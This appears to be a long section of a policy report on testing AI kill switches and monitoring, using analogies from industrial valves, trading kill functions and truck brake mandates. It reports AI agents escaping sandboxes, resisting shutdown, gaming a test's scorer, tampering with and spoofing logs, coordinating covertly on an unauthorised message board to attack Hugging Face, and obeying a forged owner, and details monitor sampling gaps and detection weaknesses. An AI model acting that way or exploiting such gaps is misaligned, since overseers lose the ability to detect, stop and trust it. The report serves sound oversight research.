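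The formula holds only if the test reveals every fault. Suppose the monthly test reveals 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The hidden faults arise at 0.002 a year, so they add 0.002 × 10 / 2 = 0.01 to the average probability of failure. The total is then about 0.0108, slightly worse than with one thorough test a year. Similarly, repeating a stop button drill more often would hardly help if the drill never checks for programs running on other firms' machines.

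Industrial plants often install a second valve in case the first one fails. If their faults were independent, two valves tested yearly would both be out of order about 0.013% of the time. But if one fault in ten affects both valves, perhaps because the same technician made the same mistake on each, those shared faults alone would disable both about 0.1% of the time. Similarly, an AI company's two kill switches could be less reliable than they appear if both depend on the same login system.

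Some plants also check that a valve hasn't stuck by moving it only part of the way, which avoids halting production. An AI company could similarly shut down 1% of the running copies of a model. That would test whether the signal gets through, but not whether customers could cope with a full shutdown.

Valves wear out at a fairly steady rate, whereas software mostly fails because of mistakes in writing or changing it. IEC 61508 treats these as systematic failures. It doesn't assign them a probability, but calls for stricter development and checking methods at higher safety integrity levels. λT/2 is therefore only a rough guide for an AI kill switch, but it helps in deciding how often to test. Suppose routine software changes break a company's switch twice a year on average, and only drills reveal this. The switch would be broken about 8% of the time with monthly drills, and more than half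 the time with yearly drills. Reducing this to 1% would take a test every three or four days, which in practice would have to be automated.

Companies run drills of this kind to find and repair faults. The drills don't prove that a switch meets a strict limit on failures. A company that drilled monthly would need almost 25 years to collect the 299 presses in a row without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

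### Kill functions in trading

Trading firms are a closer comparison than chemical plants, because their failures come from software and can happen faster than the people watching can react. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch.

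It already applied to Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had just installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened, the marker triggered the old function on the eighth server. The server kept sending orders because its count of filled orders no longer worked.

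Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers looking for the cause then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers start the old function too. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide staff in such an incident and had no control comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. It fined the firm $12 million.

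Knight would have benefited from practicing how to cut itself off from the market before anyone understood what was happening. A drill in which the staff already knew the cause would not have prepared them for this. The equivalent for an AI company is to test whether it can stop an agent without knowing why the agent is misbehaving.

The EU regulation RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that record, a firm could only stop everything. Firms must also test algorithms away from the live market, run yearly stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and be able to shut an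 algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions.

The regulation does not define "immediately" in seconds, and cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo trades that have already gone through. Still, its kill function has a clear target, since each order is either cancelled or not, whereas "every copy and running agent" of an AI system is much harder to list.

### What an AI test would measure

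A test standard for AI kill switches could borrow from both industries. The table lists seven elements, with example measures and what companies or researchers have published so far.

| Element | Example measure | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Longest time from the order to the last model output, under heavy load | 35 seconds at most, for OpenAI's research systems |
| Completeness | Whether every copy, agent and program started by an agent has stopped | No figures |
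| Authority | Time to reach someone who may order the stop and someone who can carry it out | One real order, in June 2026; no drill results |
| Safe fallback | Whether services that depend on the model keep their basic functions | No figures |
| False and forged orders | Share of fake orders obeyed, and of genuine ones refused | Individual failures; no rates |
| Restart | Whether the fault returns when service does | One staged return, in June 2026 |
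| Unannounced drills | How often they happen, and how many succeed | No published results |

#### Time to halt

The 35 seconds refer to Control Room, a central service that OpenAI announced in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system stops the job, the software refuses its requests for further output. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, which is used so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

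Control Room does not rely on the job's own code to obey, and if the service fails, the model software denies all requests, like a valve that closes when it loses power. It has the same drawback, since a fault in Control Room could stop research unnecessarily. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, reports that OpenAI first applied this denial mode to its frontier research and was about to extend it to the rest.

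OpenAI built its kill switch after an earlier stop mechanism failed in real use. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was then supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

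OpenAI measures the 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the order. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff then have 30 minutes to check the alert, and the process stops if they cannot clear it in that time. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay.

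Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second, or roughly $6 million every 35 seconds. If a regulator copied OpenAI's figure into a standard for agents that trade shares or control machinery, the limit might therefore be far too loose.

The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent results for different operating conditions, nor any count of how often it has used the system or stopped a job because of a false alert. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has other means of taking down its public models, but the article doesn't give times for them. An outside tester could fill some of these gaps by stopping jobs at random moments, including when the servers are busy. By the rule of three, about 300 stops in a row within 35 seconds would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer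 than 1% take longer under those conditions.

#### Completeness

Knight Capital's error was the simplest kind of completeness failure, because it missed one server out of eight. A kill switch should likewise fail its test if even one copy of the model survives, since that copy might be able to start others.

Control Room blocks output from every model linked to the stopped job. CIOL notes that the job's own program may keep running, although it can get no more output through the controlled system. A program that already has a list of files to delete could presumably keep deleting them.

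Testers also need to know what should have stopped, and the company's own list may be wrong. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. A tester could measure how well these checks work by secretly starting 30 unregistered copies of a model in different parts of the company's systems. If the company found all 30, the share it misses would probably be below 10%, provided the planted copies were about as easy to find as other unregistered copies.

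The copies that an agent started itself may be the hardest to find. In a September 2025 study cited by Perez, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop should work through controls that the model cannot reach. To test this, testers have to let the model try to reach them. OpenAI tests its containment this way, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of its strongest models continually try to get onto the live internet or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The same method could show whether a model can keep obtaining output after a stop order.

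Another approach is to put the control in the hardware. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for this in 2025 because safety software assumes people can shut the system down, according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. Perez describes proposals for chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their permission. The manufacturer or regulator could then stop a chip without sending it a signal, by refusing to renew. However, the chip could keep running until its current permission expired, which could take almost a day if it needed permission once a day.

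#### Authority to order a stop

The clearest case of a government ordering an AI company to cut access came in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and had given a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that it had 90 minutes to do so.

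The order was narrow, but the company stopped its service more broadly because it did not have a narrow enough switch. In a drill, testers could have found the problem beforehand by asking the company to cut off one category of users and checking who else lost access. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a popular model from public use at short notice. It is weak evidence about stopping an escaped agent, since Anthropic was shutting down its own service and nothing resisted the shutdown.

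The order was an export control and did not invoke a kill switch law. The government based it on a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, describes the same uncertainty in current proposals, which leave unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

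A kill switch also works only if someone uses it. Perez studied 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. In most of the other 241, a company withdrew the product, or an agency, a court or a service provider stopped the system. A technical cutoff built into the system stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases in which the system was not stopped, Perez judged that somebody had a means of stopping it and did not use it. Together with the 241 successful stops, this means that nearly half of all the incidents had a usable stop, though in most of those nobody used it. In the remaining 632 cases a stop was possible but missing. Legal authority was lacking in 506 of them, but in 30 of the 35 that involved systems acting on their own, the technology was lacking.

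These figures are less reliable than they look. Two AI models classified the incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Many of the "legal" gaps concern deepfakes and similar content, which the study's rules assigned to that category. The database collects things that went wrong, so it will seldom include a switch that worked without trouble, and regulators cannot use it to estimate how often kill switches fail on demand. The database is better evidence that companies and governments need practice in deciding to use them.

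People may not use an emergency stop button even when there is one. Perez writes that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, so the campaign may have helped, though two accidents prove little.

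#### False and forged orders

Making a system easier to stop also makes it easier for the wrong person to stop. Perez cites a test in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also target the safety equipment. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

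A test should measure how often a kill switch obeys fake shutdown orders and how often it rejects or delays genuine ones, because a company can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If a system required three directors to confirm every order, it would probably reject nearly all fake orders, but it might also take an hour to carry out a genuine one at night. Testers could send genuine and fake orders through the normal channels and record how many of each the system obeys and how long the genuine ones take. They should also send fake orders using stolen passwords, as an attacker probably would. The agent being stopped should have no part in judging whether an order is valid.

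#### Safe fallback and restart

An abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A chemical reaction that loses its cooling may run out of control, so plants shut down in a set order. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. An AI agent halfway through moving hospital records to a new database might need a controlled stop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but does not define a safe state.

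The developer can test its own servers, but its customers are responsible for their own fallbacks. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations needs staff who can still schedule them by hand, and the developer cannot know whether the hospital has them. The developer and its customers could run a joint drill, switching the model off for an hour and recording which services stopped and for how long. This would also help officials choose between a narrow and a broad stop, since they would know roughly how much disruption a broad one causes.

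Restarting needs a test as well. After training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, finishing on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Perez notes that no AI law surveyed specifies who may approve a return to service, or on what evidence. For an agent, one obvious check is whether old instructions are still in a queue, since the agent may then resume the same task as soon as the model starts answering again.

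#### Unannounced drills

A company that schedules a shutdown drill in advance can make sure its best engineers are on duty. An unannounced drill also tests whether an employee working on a Sunday knows where the switch is and feels authorised to use it. Most organisations probably need to improve, given the lack of tested shutdowns in the Kiteworks survey.

Drills on live services can do harm, so a standard might combine frequent small drills with rare large ones. A company could automatically stop a few randomly chosen agents every day, one region's service every few months, and everything once a year at a quiet time. The small drills would catch faults introduced by software changes, and the large ones would test capacity, communication between firms and customers' fallbacks. A company that ran only the small drills would leave some faults undetected, like the plant whose monthly test misses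 one fault in ten.

Several of the most useful drills would involve firms that have no duty to take part. Perez compares this with the response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet providers and the bodies that register web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain it, and one participant recalled that nobody could force the others to do anything because they would quit. A law could require the firms that share an agent's infrastructure to agree on a plan and rehearse it before the agent goes into service, as Perez recommends.

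### Openly released weights

All of these tests assume that somebody controls the copies of a model. That assumption fails for open-weight models, because neither the developer nor the website hosting the file can shut down copies that people have already downloaded. It also fails for stolen weights.

Suppose a developer runs 200 copies of an open model on its own servers and strangers run 10,000 elsewhere. A perfect kill switch on the developer's side would stop about 2% of all the copies. In practice nobody would know how many copies strangers were running, so a tester could not calculate the percentage.

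Other points in the table would still work in some cases. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server whatever model is on it, if it knows what the customer is doing. An internet provider can block an address. Chips that needed regular permission to run could stop any model on them, but this would not affect chips already sold without that feature, and officials would need a way to tell harmful uses from ordinary ones. Of these measures, probably only cutting off the power would work against someone running a small model on a home computer with no internet connection.

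A standard could test only the copies of a model that its developer controls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have limited its shutdown duty to those copies. This is fair to developers, but it would produce odd results. A company that published a model's weights and then closed its own service would pass the test immediately because it would have no copies left to stop, while a company that kept its model private would have to show that every copy halted.

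For a model with publicly released weights, a regulator could require developers to report kill switch test results for the copies they control and to state plainly that other copies exist which the switch does not affect. If a model is dangerous enough to need an emergency stop, the regulator would have to consider this limit before the weights are released, because no later test or order could recall them.

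## Testing monitoring systems

A kill switch is useful only after somebody notices that a system needs stopping. Laws call this work "monitoring", which covers keeping logs, automatically detecting dangerous behaviour, having people review the alarms, and reporting incidents. These activities depend on one another, so a company can do one well and still miss an escaped agent because another failed.

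### How each activity can fail

Logs help detect incidents only if somebody searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic had logged the tests, and in July it found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked some tests with internet access, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

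The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Logs can also have gaps. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests in chats with contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same setting also stopped the system from recording what the filter would have flagged, so Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. It found no evidence of worrying misuse, but the absence of alarms over those eleven months could not have shown whether contractors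 had made dangerous requests.

A monitoring system can detect a problem without passing it on for human review. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes two occasions when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged both. But a second stage, which filters out false alarms and selects the worst cases for people to read, passed on neither, probably because it focuses on behaviour that could lead to catastrophe.

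Human reviewers mostly see harmless cases. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake describes testing its detector on internal activity. Of the 610 sessions it flagged, 561 were authorised work, such as security reviews and troubleshooting. Reviewers confirmed only 21 as dangerous, and 28 were unclear. At half an hour per review, they would spend about 15 hours for every dangerous session they confirmed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% report burnout.

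Reporting depends on the other three activities, because a company can report only what it notices. Even a prompt report may leave the developer without the evidence it needs. In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times, deliberately giving the models internet access, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that Anthropic raised its risk rating mainly because of this test, although the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

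METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents at major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

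### The July break-in

The attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when monitors are not running. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the company does not intend) but was not running them on ExploitGym, the hacking test in which the attack began.

METR sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

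About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that refused to take part and called another agent's uploads malicious in its written reasoning. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had a clear warning.

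The board also existed before the attack began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that it was wiped and rebuilt before the break-in. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models had been coordinating in this way for months, and his *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning.

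According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A test of logging should therefore check that records exist and that they match what happened on the network.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded attack through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the July gap is closed for similar behaviour, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI knew this one in detail when it improved the system. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

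### Planting known cases

Testers can check a monitoring system from detection to human response by planting known dangerous cases among a company's ordinary activity and counting how many lead a person to act. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

The testers first choose the cases, such as an agent that copies passwords or tries to reach the internet from a closed environment. They spread these cases across all the places where the company's agents work, including those the monitor may not cover. Inserting an old transcript into the monitor's queue takes little work, but it does not test the logging. To test that too, the testers must run a live agent that performs a harmless imitation of the dangerous act. The reviewers do not know about the exercise, but a few managers do, so that they can prevent an unnecessary data centre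 shutdown.

The testers then set a limit on the false positive rate. If the company's agents produce five million exchanges a week and its staff can review 50 alarms, the monitor can flag at most one harmless exchange in 100,000. The testers choose the monitor's thresholds on ordinary traffic to meet that limit, and keep them unchanged while they count how many planted cases it catches.

As with watermark detectors, a monitor's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it flags ordinary activity. Anthropic replaced its monitor with a version that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. On 69 recordings of Mythos Preview completing a secret side task, the detection rate rose from 70% to 93%. But the share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from better judgement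 rather than from raising more alarms.

Finally, the testers follow each planted case along the chain. The table shows invented results for 200 cases.

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share that passed the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Recorded in a log | 190 | 95% |
| Read by the monitor | 140 | 74% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 126 | 90% |
| Passed on by the second-stage filter | 100 | 79% |
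| Judged dangerous by a person | 90 | 90% |
| Acted on within an hour | 60 | 67% |

This company could truthfully advertise a monitor with a 90% detection rate, even though its whole chain caught only 30% of the cases in time. With 200 cases, the true figure for the chain is probably between 24% and 36%. Going by the table, a perfect monitor would raise the final count from 60 to about 67, whereas making sure that staff always act within the hour would raise it to 90.

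Published tests cover only parts of this chain. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and its second-stage filter forwarded four of them. Five cases are too few to establish a detection rate. The company did not run the same check on the filter behind its other monitor or evaluate how well its follow-up investigations work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat the system.

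NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use and evaluate whether their measurement methods work. The framework is voluntary and does not set a detection rate, sample size or time limit.

### Time until a person acts

A test of a monitoring system should measure the time from the dangerous act to its containment. Business Today reports that in OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system flagged a model's connection to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This appears to be the run that somebody had to shut down by hand about two and a half hours later. A test that stopped timing when the review began would have recorded at most 18 minutes.

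Part of the delay comes from the time between checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's reviewer model checks training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and when an agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, so the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, a dangerous act would go unreviewed for 15 minutes on average.

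Anthropic's main internal monitoring works after the fact, and its researchers read about 50 cases a week by hand. The company relies on this monitoring for harm that staff can reverse. A standard could therefore allow days to detect sabotaged research code, for example, but only minutes to detect an agent copying passwords. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

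### The share of activity covered

Companies save computing power by checking only a sample of activity. According to rud.is, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives sampling rates ranging from 25% for important actions by common coding agents to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. If the monitor samples a share s of actions at random, the chance that it reads at least one of an agent's k dangerous actions is 1 − (1 − s)^k. The table applies this formula to four of the published rates.

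| Internal activity | Share sampled | Chance of reading at least one of 10 actions | Chance of reading at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important actions of common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Written reasoning from agents that use tools | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| All other traffic | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

According to rud.is, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the category sampled at 0.2%. In that category, the monitor would miss even an incident with 100 dangerous actions more than 80% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that, as part of its response, the company extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

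Anthropic argues that incomplete coverage may be enough. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to do harm and takes each with probability p. The probability that it does so exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This is greatest when p = 1/n, where it falls towards 37% as n grows. So a model that misbehaves at random will, more often than not, do so either never or at least twice, and in the second case the monitor has more than one chance to catch it. This helps when the monitor reads a quarter of the actions, but when it reads only 0.2%, a second chance adds little.

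Some activity escapes monitoring entirely. Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company learned of the agents from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

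Random sampling can also reveal what a detector misses. The OpenAI checks that use the least computing power are activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Diario TI reports that the company also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag to the reviewer model. If the reviewer found three real cases in that sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in all, though the number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. This method uses real behaviour, but it counts only the cases the reviewer model can recognise.

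### Why planted cases may be easier to spot

A planted case may be more obvious than a real one because somebody wrote it to be dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, its current monitor flagged 100% of artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but five of seven real transcripts that the company had set aside for reckless or insecure behaviour. The earlier monitor had flagged 92% of the artificial transcripts and six of the real ones, so the upgrade improved the score only on the artificial ones, although the sample of real transcripts is tiny.

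Testers may also choose cases that the monitor is already good at finding. If they collect past incidents that the company's own monitor discovered, the monitor will do well because the collection leaves out the incidents it missed. Cases discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or a lost computing job, make a fairer test.

A monitor's detection rate also depends on how much activity it has to review. On one public set of hard cases, Anthropic's current monitor detected 87%. When researchers placed 200,000 tokens of harmless activity before each case, it detected 63%, and when they also added 200,000 tokens after each case, it detected 32%. Anthropic notes that the last arrangement is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during a long task. Still, a tester who plants short, self-contained cases would probably overstate the detection rate for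 agents that work all day.

Artificial cases can be harder to detect than recorded ones. Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the model's output and reasoning, flagged 96% of recorded attempts at secret side tasks but only 72% of artificial pieces of reasoning. The monitor sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

When the planted case involves a live model, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Recorded transcripts avoid this problem because the behaviour in them is already fixed, but they go out of date as models change.

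### What outsiders could judge

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave little credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

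The reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version of the report contained examples that the published one left out. They had only that internal report to work from, described their review as relatively lightweight, and had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication, though the company removed nothing. Their judgement is therefore an informed reading of documents rather than a measured detection rate.

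According to rud.is, Anthropic withheld the details to keep descriptions of the weaknesses out of search engines and future models' training data. Results from planted cases could ease this conflict between secrecy and disclosure. For example, a company could publish that its chain caught 60 of 200 cases in time without revealing where it missed the other 140.

### Why detection rates fall

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model writing its thoughts down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next.

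Anthropic's interpretability researchers are developing tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Testing these monitors requires cases in which the model's written reasoning looks harmless and the danger shows only in its internal activity. Researchers can create some of these cases by training a model to hide a known goal, but a model that develops a goal on its own may represent it differently.

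The way people use agents also changes. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents act directly, such as by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents used. A set of planted cases from 2024 would contain too few such actions. Companies also adjust their monitoring systems. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly updated its second-stage filters without checking the effect on the detection rate.

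A company could detect such declines by continually planting a few test cases. If its monitor normally flags 90% of them, ten new cases a week would usually reveal a fall to 70% within about a month. The company needs to replace the cases regularly, because a team that sees the same ones every week will tune the monitor to them.

### Crisis detection in companion chatbots

Consumer law already requires a kind of monitoring that planted cases would be well suited to test. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and meet users' social needs. Operators must maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

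From July 2027, California operators must also report every year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count is weak evidence of whether the detector works. An operator that issued 5,000 referrals may have reached nearly every user in crisis or one in ten, and an operator could raise its count by showing a hotline number after every message. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not specify a detection rate.

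Testers could work with clinicians to write test conversations, run them through the live service, and count the referrals at a fixed false positive rate. That rate could be higher than for rogue agents, because an unnecessary hotline number wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while an unnecessary security alarm may waste half an hour of an engineer's. People would still learn to ignore the notices if they saw too many.

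As with AI agents, testing only easy cases would overstate how well the detector works. A tester might write "I want to kill myself" in the first message, but a real user may mention giving away a pet after three hours of talk about school. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The test would need long conversations with indirect signs of risk, and a rule for which of them should trigger a referral. Clinicians do not always agree on such matters. When OpenAI asked experts in 2025 to judge whether chatbot replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

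## Safety devices mandated before they worked in service

Few AI laws yet require anyone to test a watermark, a kill switch or a monitor under realistic conditions. US regulators have required other safety devices with little evidence of how they would perform in everyday use, and court decisions and accident statistics show the results. Truck brakes are the most useful case because regulators mandated the same device twice, the second time after a long trial on trucks in commercial use.

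### Truck anti-lock brakes: the first mandate

When a truck driver brakes hard on a wet road, the wheels can lock, meaning they stop turning and slide. The driver may lose steering, or the truck may jackknife, with the trailer swinging round and folding against the cab. An anti-lock system senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases its brake.

In the early 1970s, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, wrote Standard 121, a performance standard for trucks with air brakes. A truck traveling at 60 miles per hour had to stop within a set distance, at first 217 feet, while staying inside a 12-foot lane and without any wheel locking for more than a moment. The standard did not require anti-lock brakes, but in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court,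 found that manufacturers could not in practice meet the standard without them.

The short stopping distances also required much stronger front brakes. If the anti-lock system failed, hard braking with these brakes could lock the front wheels or pull the truck to one side, so a truck with a failed system could be more dangerous than an older truck that never had one.

NHTSA believed the technology was ready because anti-lock devices had worked on some cars and aircraft. The agency did no reliability testing of vehicles with the new components before the standard took effect in early 1975, apart from one commissioned study that did not include stops at the higher speeds. When truck makers and operators complained in 1974 that anti-lock devices were unreliable, the agency replied that the devices had covered millions of miles with no more faults than other truck equipment.

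Serious problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Stopping distances for similar trucks varied by as much as 20%, so makers fitted even stronger brakes to make sure every truck would pass. Radio interference made some anti-lock systems malfunction. On some trucks the warning light flashed continuously, and on others it stayed dark when the system had failed. Some drivers and fleet managers disconnected the light, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the anti-lock devices on its new buses when they arrived.

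Spot checks found far more faults than users had reported. Consolidated Freightways found that 65% of the anti-lock devices on its trailers malfunctioned, and a later check found 48%. General Motors had told its customers to report defects, but its own check found 59% of units not working. The samples were small, as the court acknowledged, but they undermined one of NHTSA's main arguments, that it had received no reports of accidents caused by anti-lock brakes. In the summer of 1975 the agency tested three tractor-trailers that met the standard.

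NHTSA meanwhile kept relaxing the rule, raising the permitted stopping distance in four steps from 217 to 293 feet and suspending the standard for buses. *Chaos in USA*, a February 1976 report in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, describes truck makers who had temporarily stopped fitting the systems and no longer knew what they should be doing.

In April 1978 the court struck down the 60 mph stopping-distance requirements. It agreed that trucks needed better brakes and that anti-lock systems would help once manufacturers had perfected them. But it held that NHTSA had to be reasonably sure that its rules did not make the roads more dangerous. The agency could mandate anti-lock brakes again only with more convincing evidence about the reliability and safety of vehicles in use.

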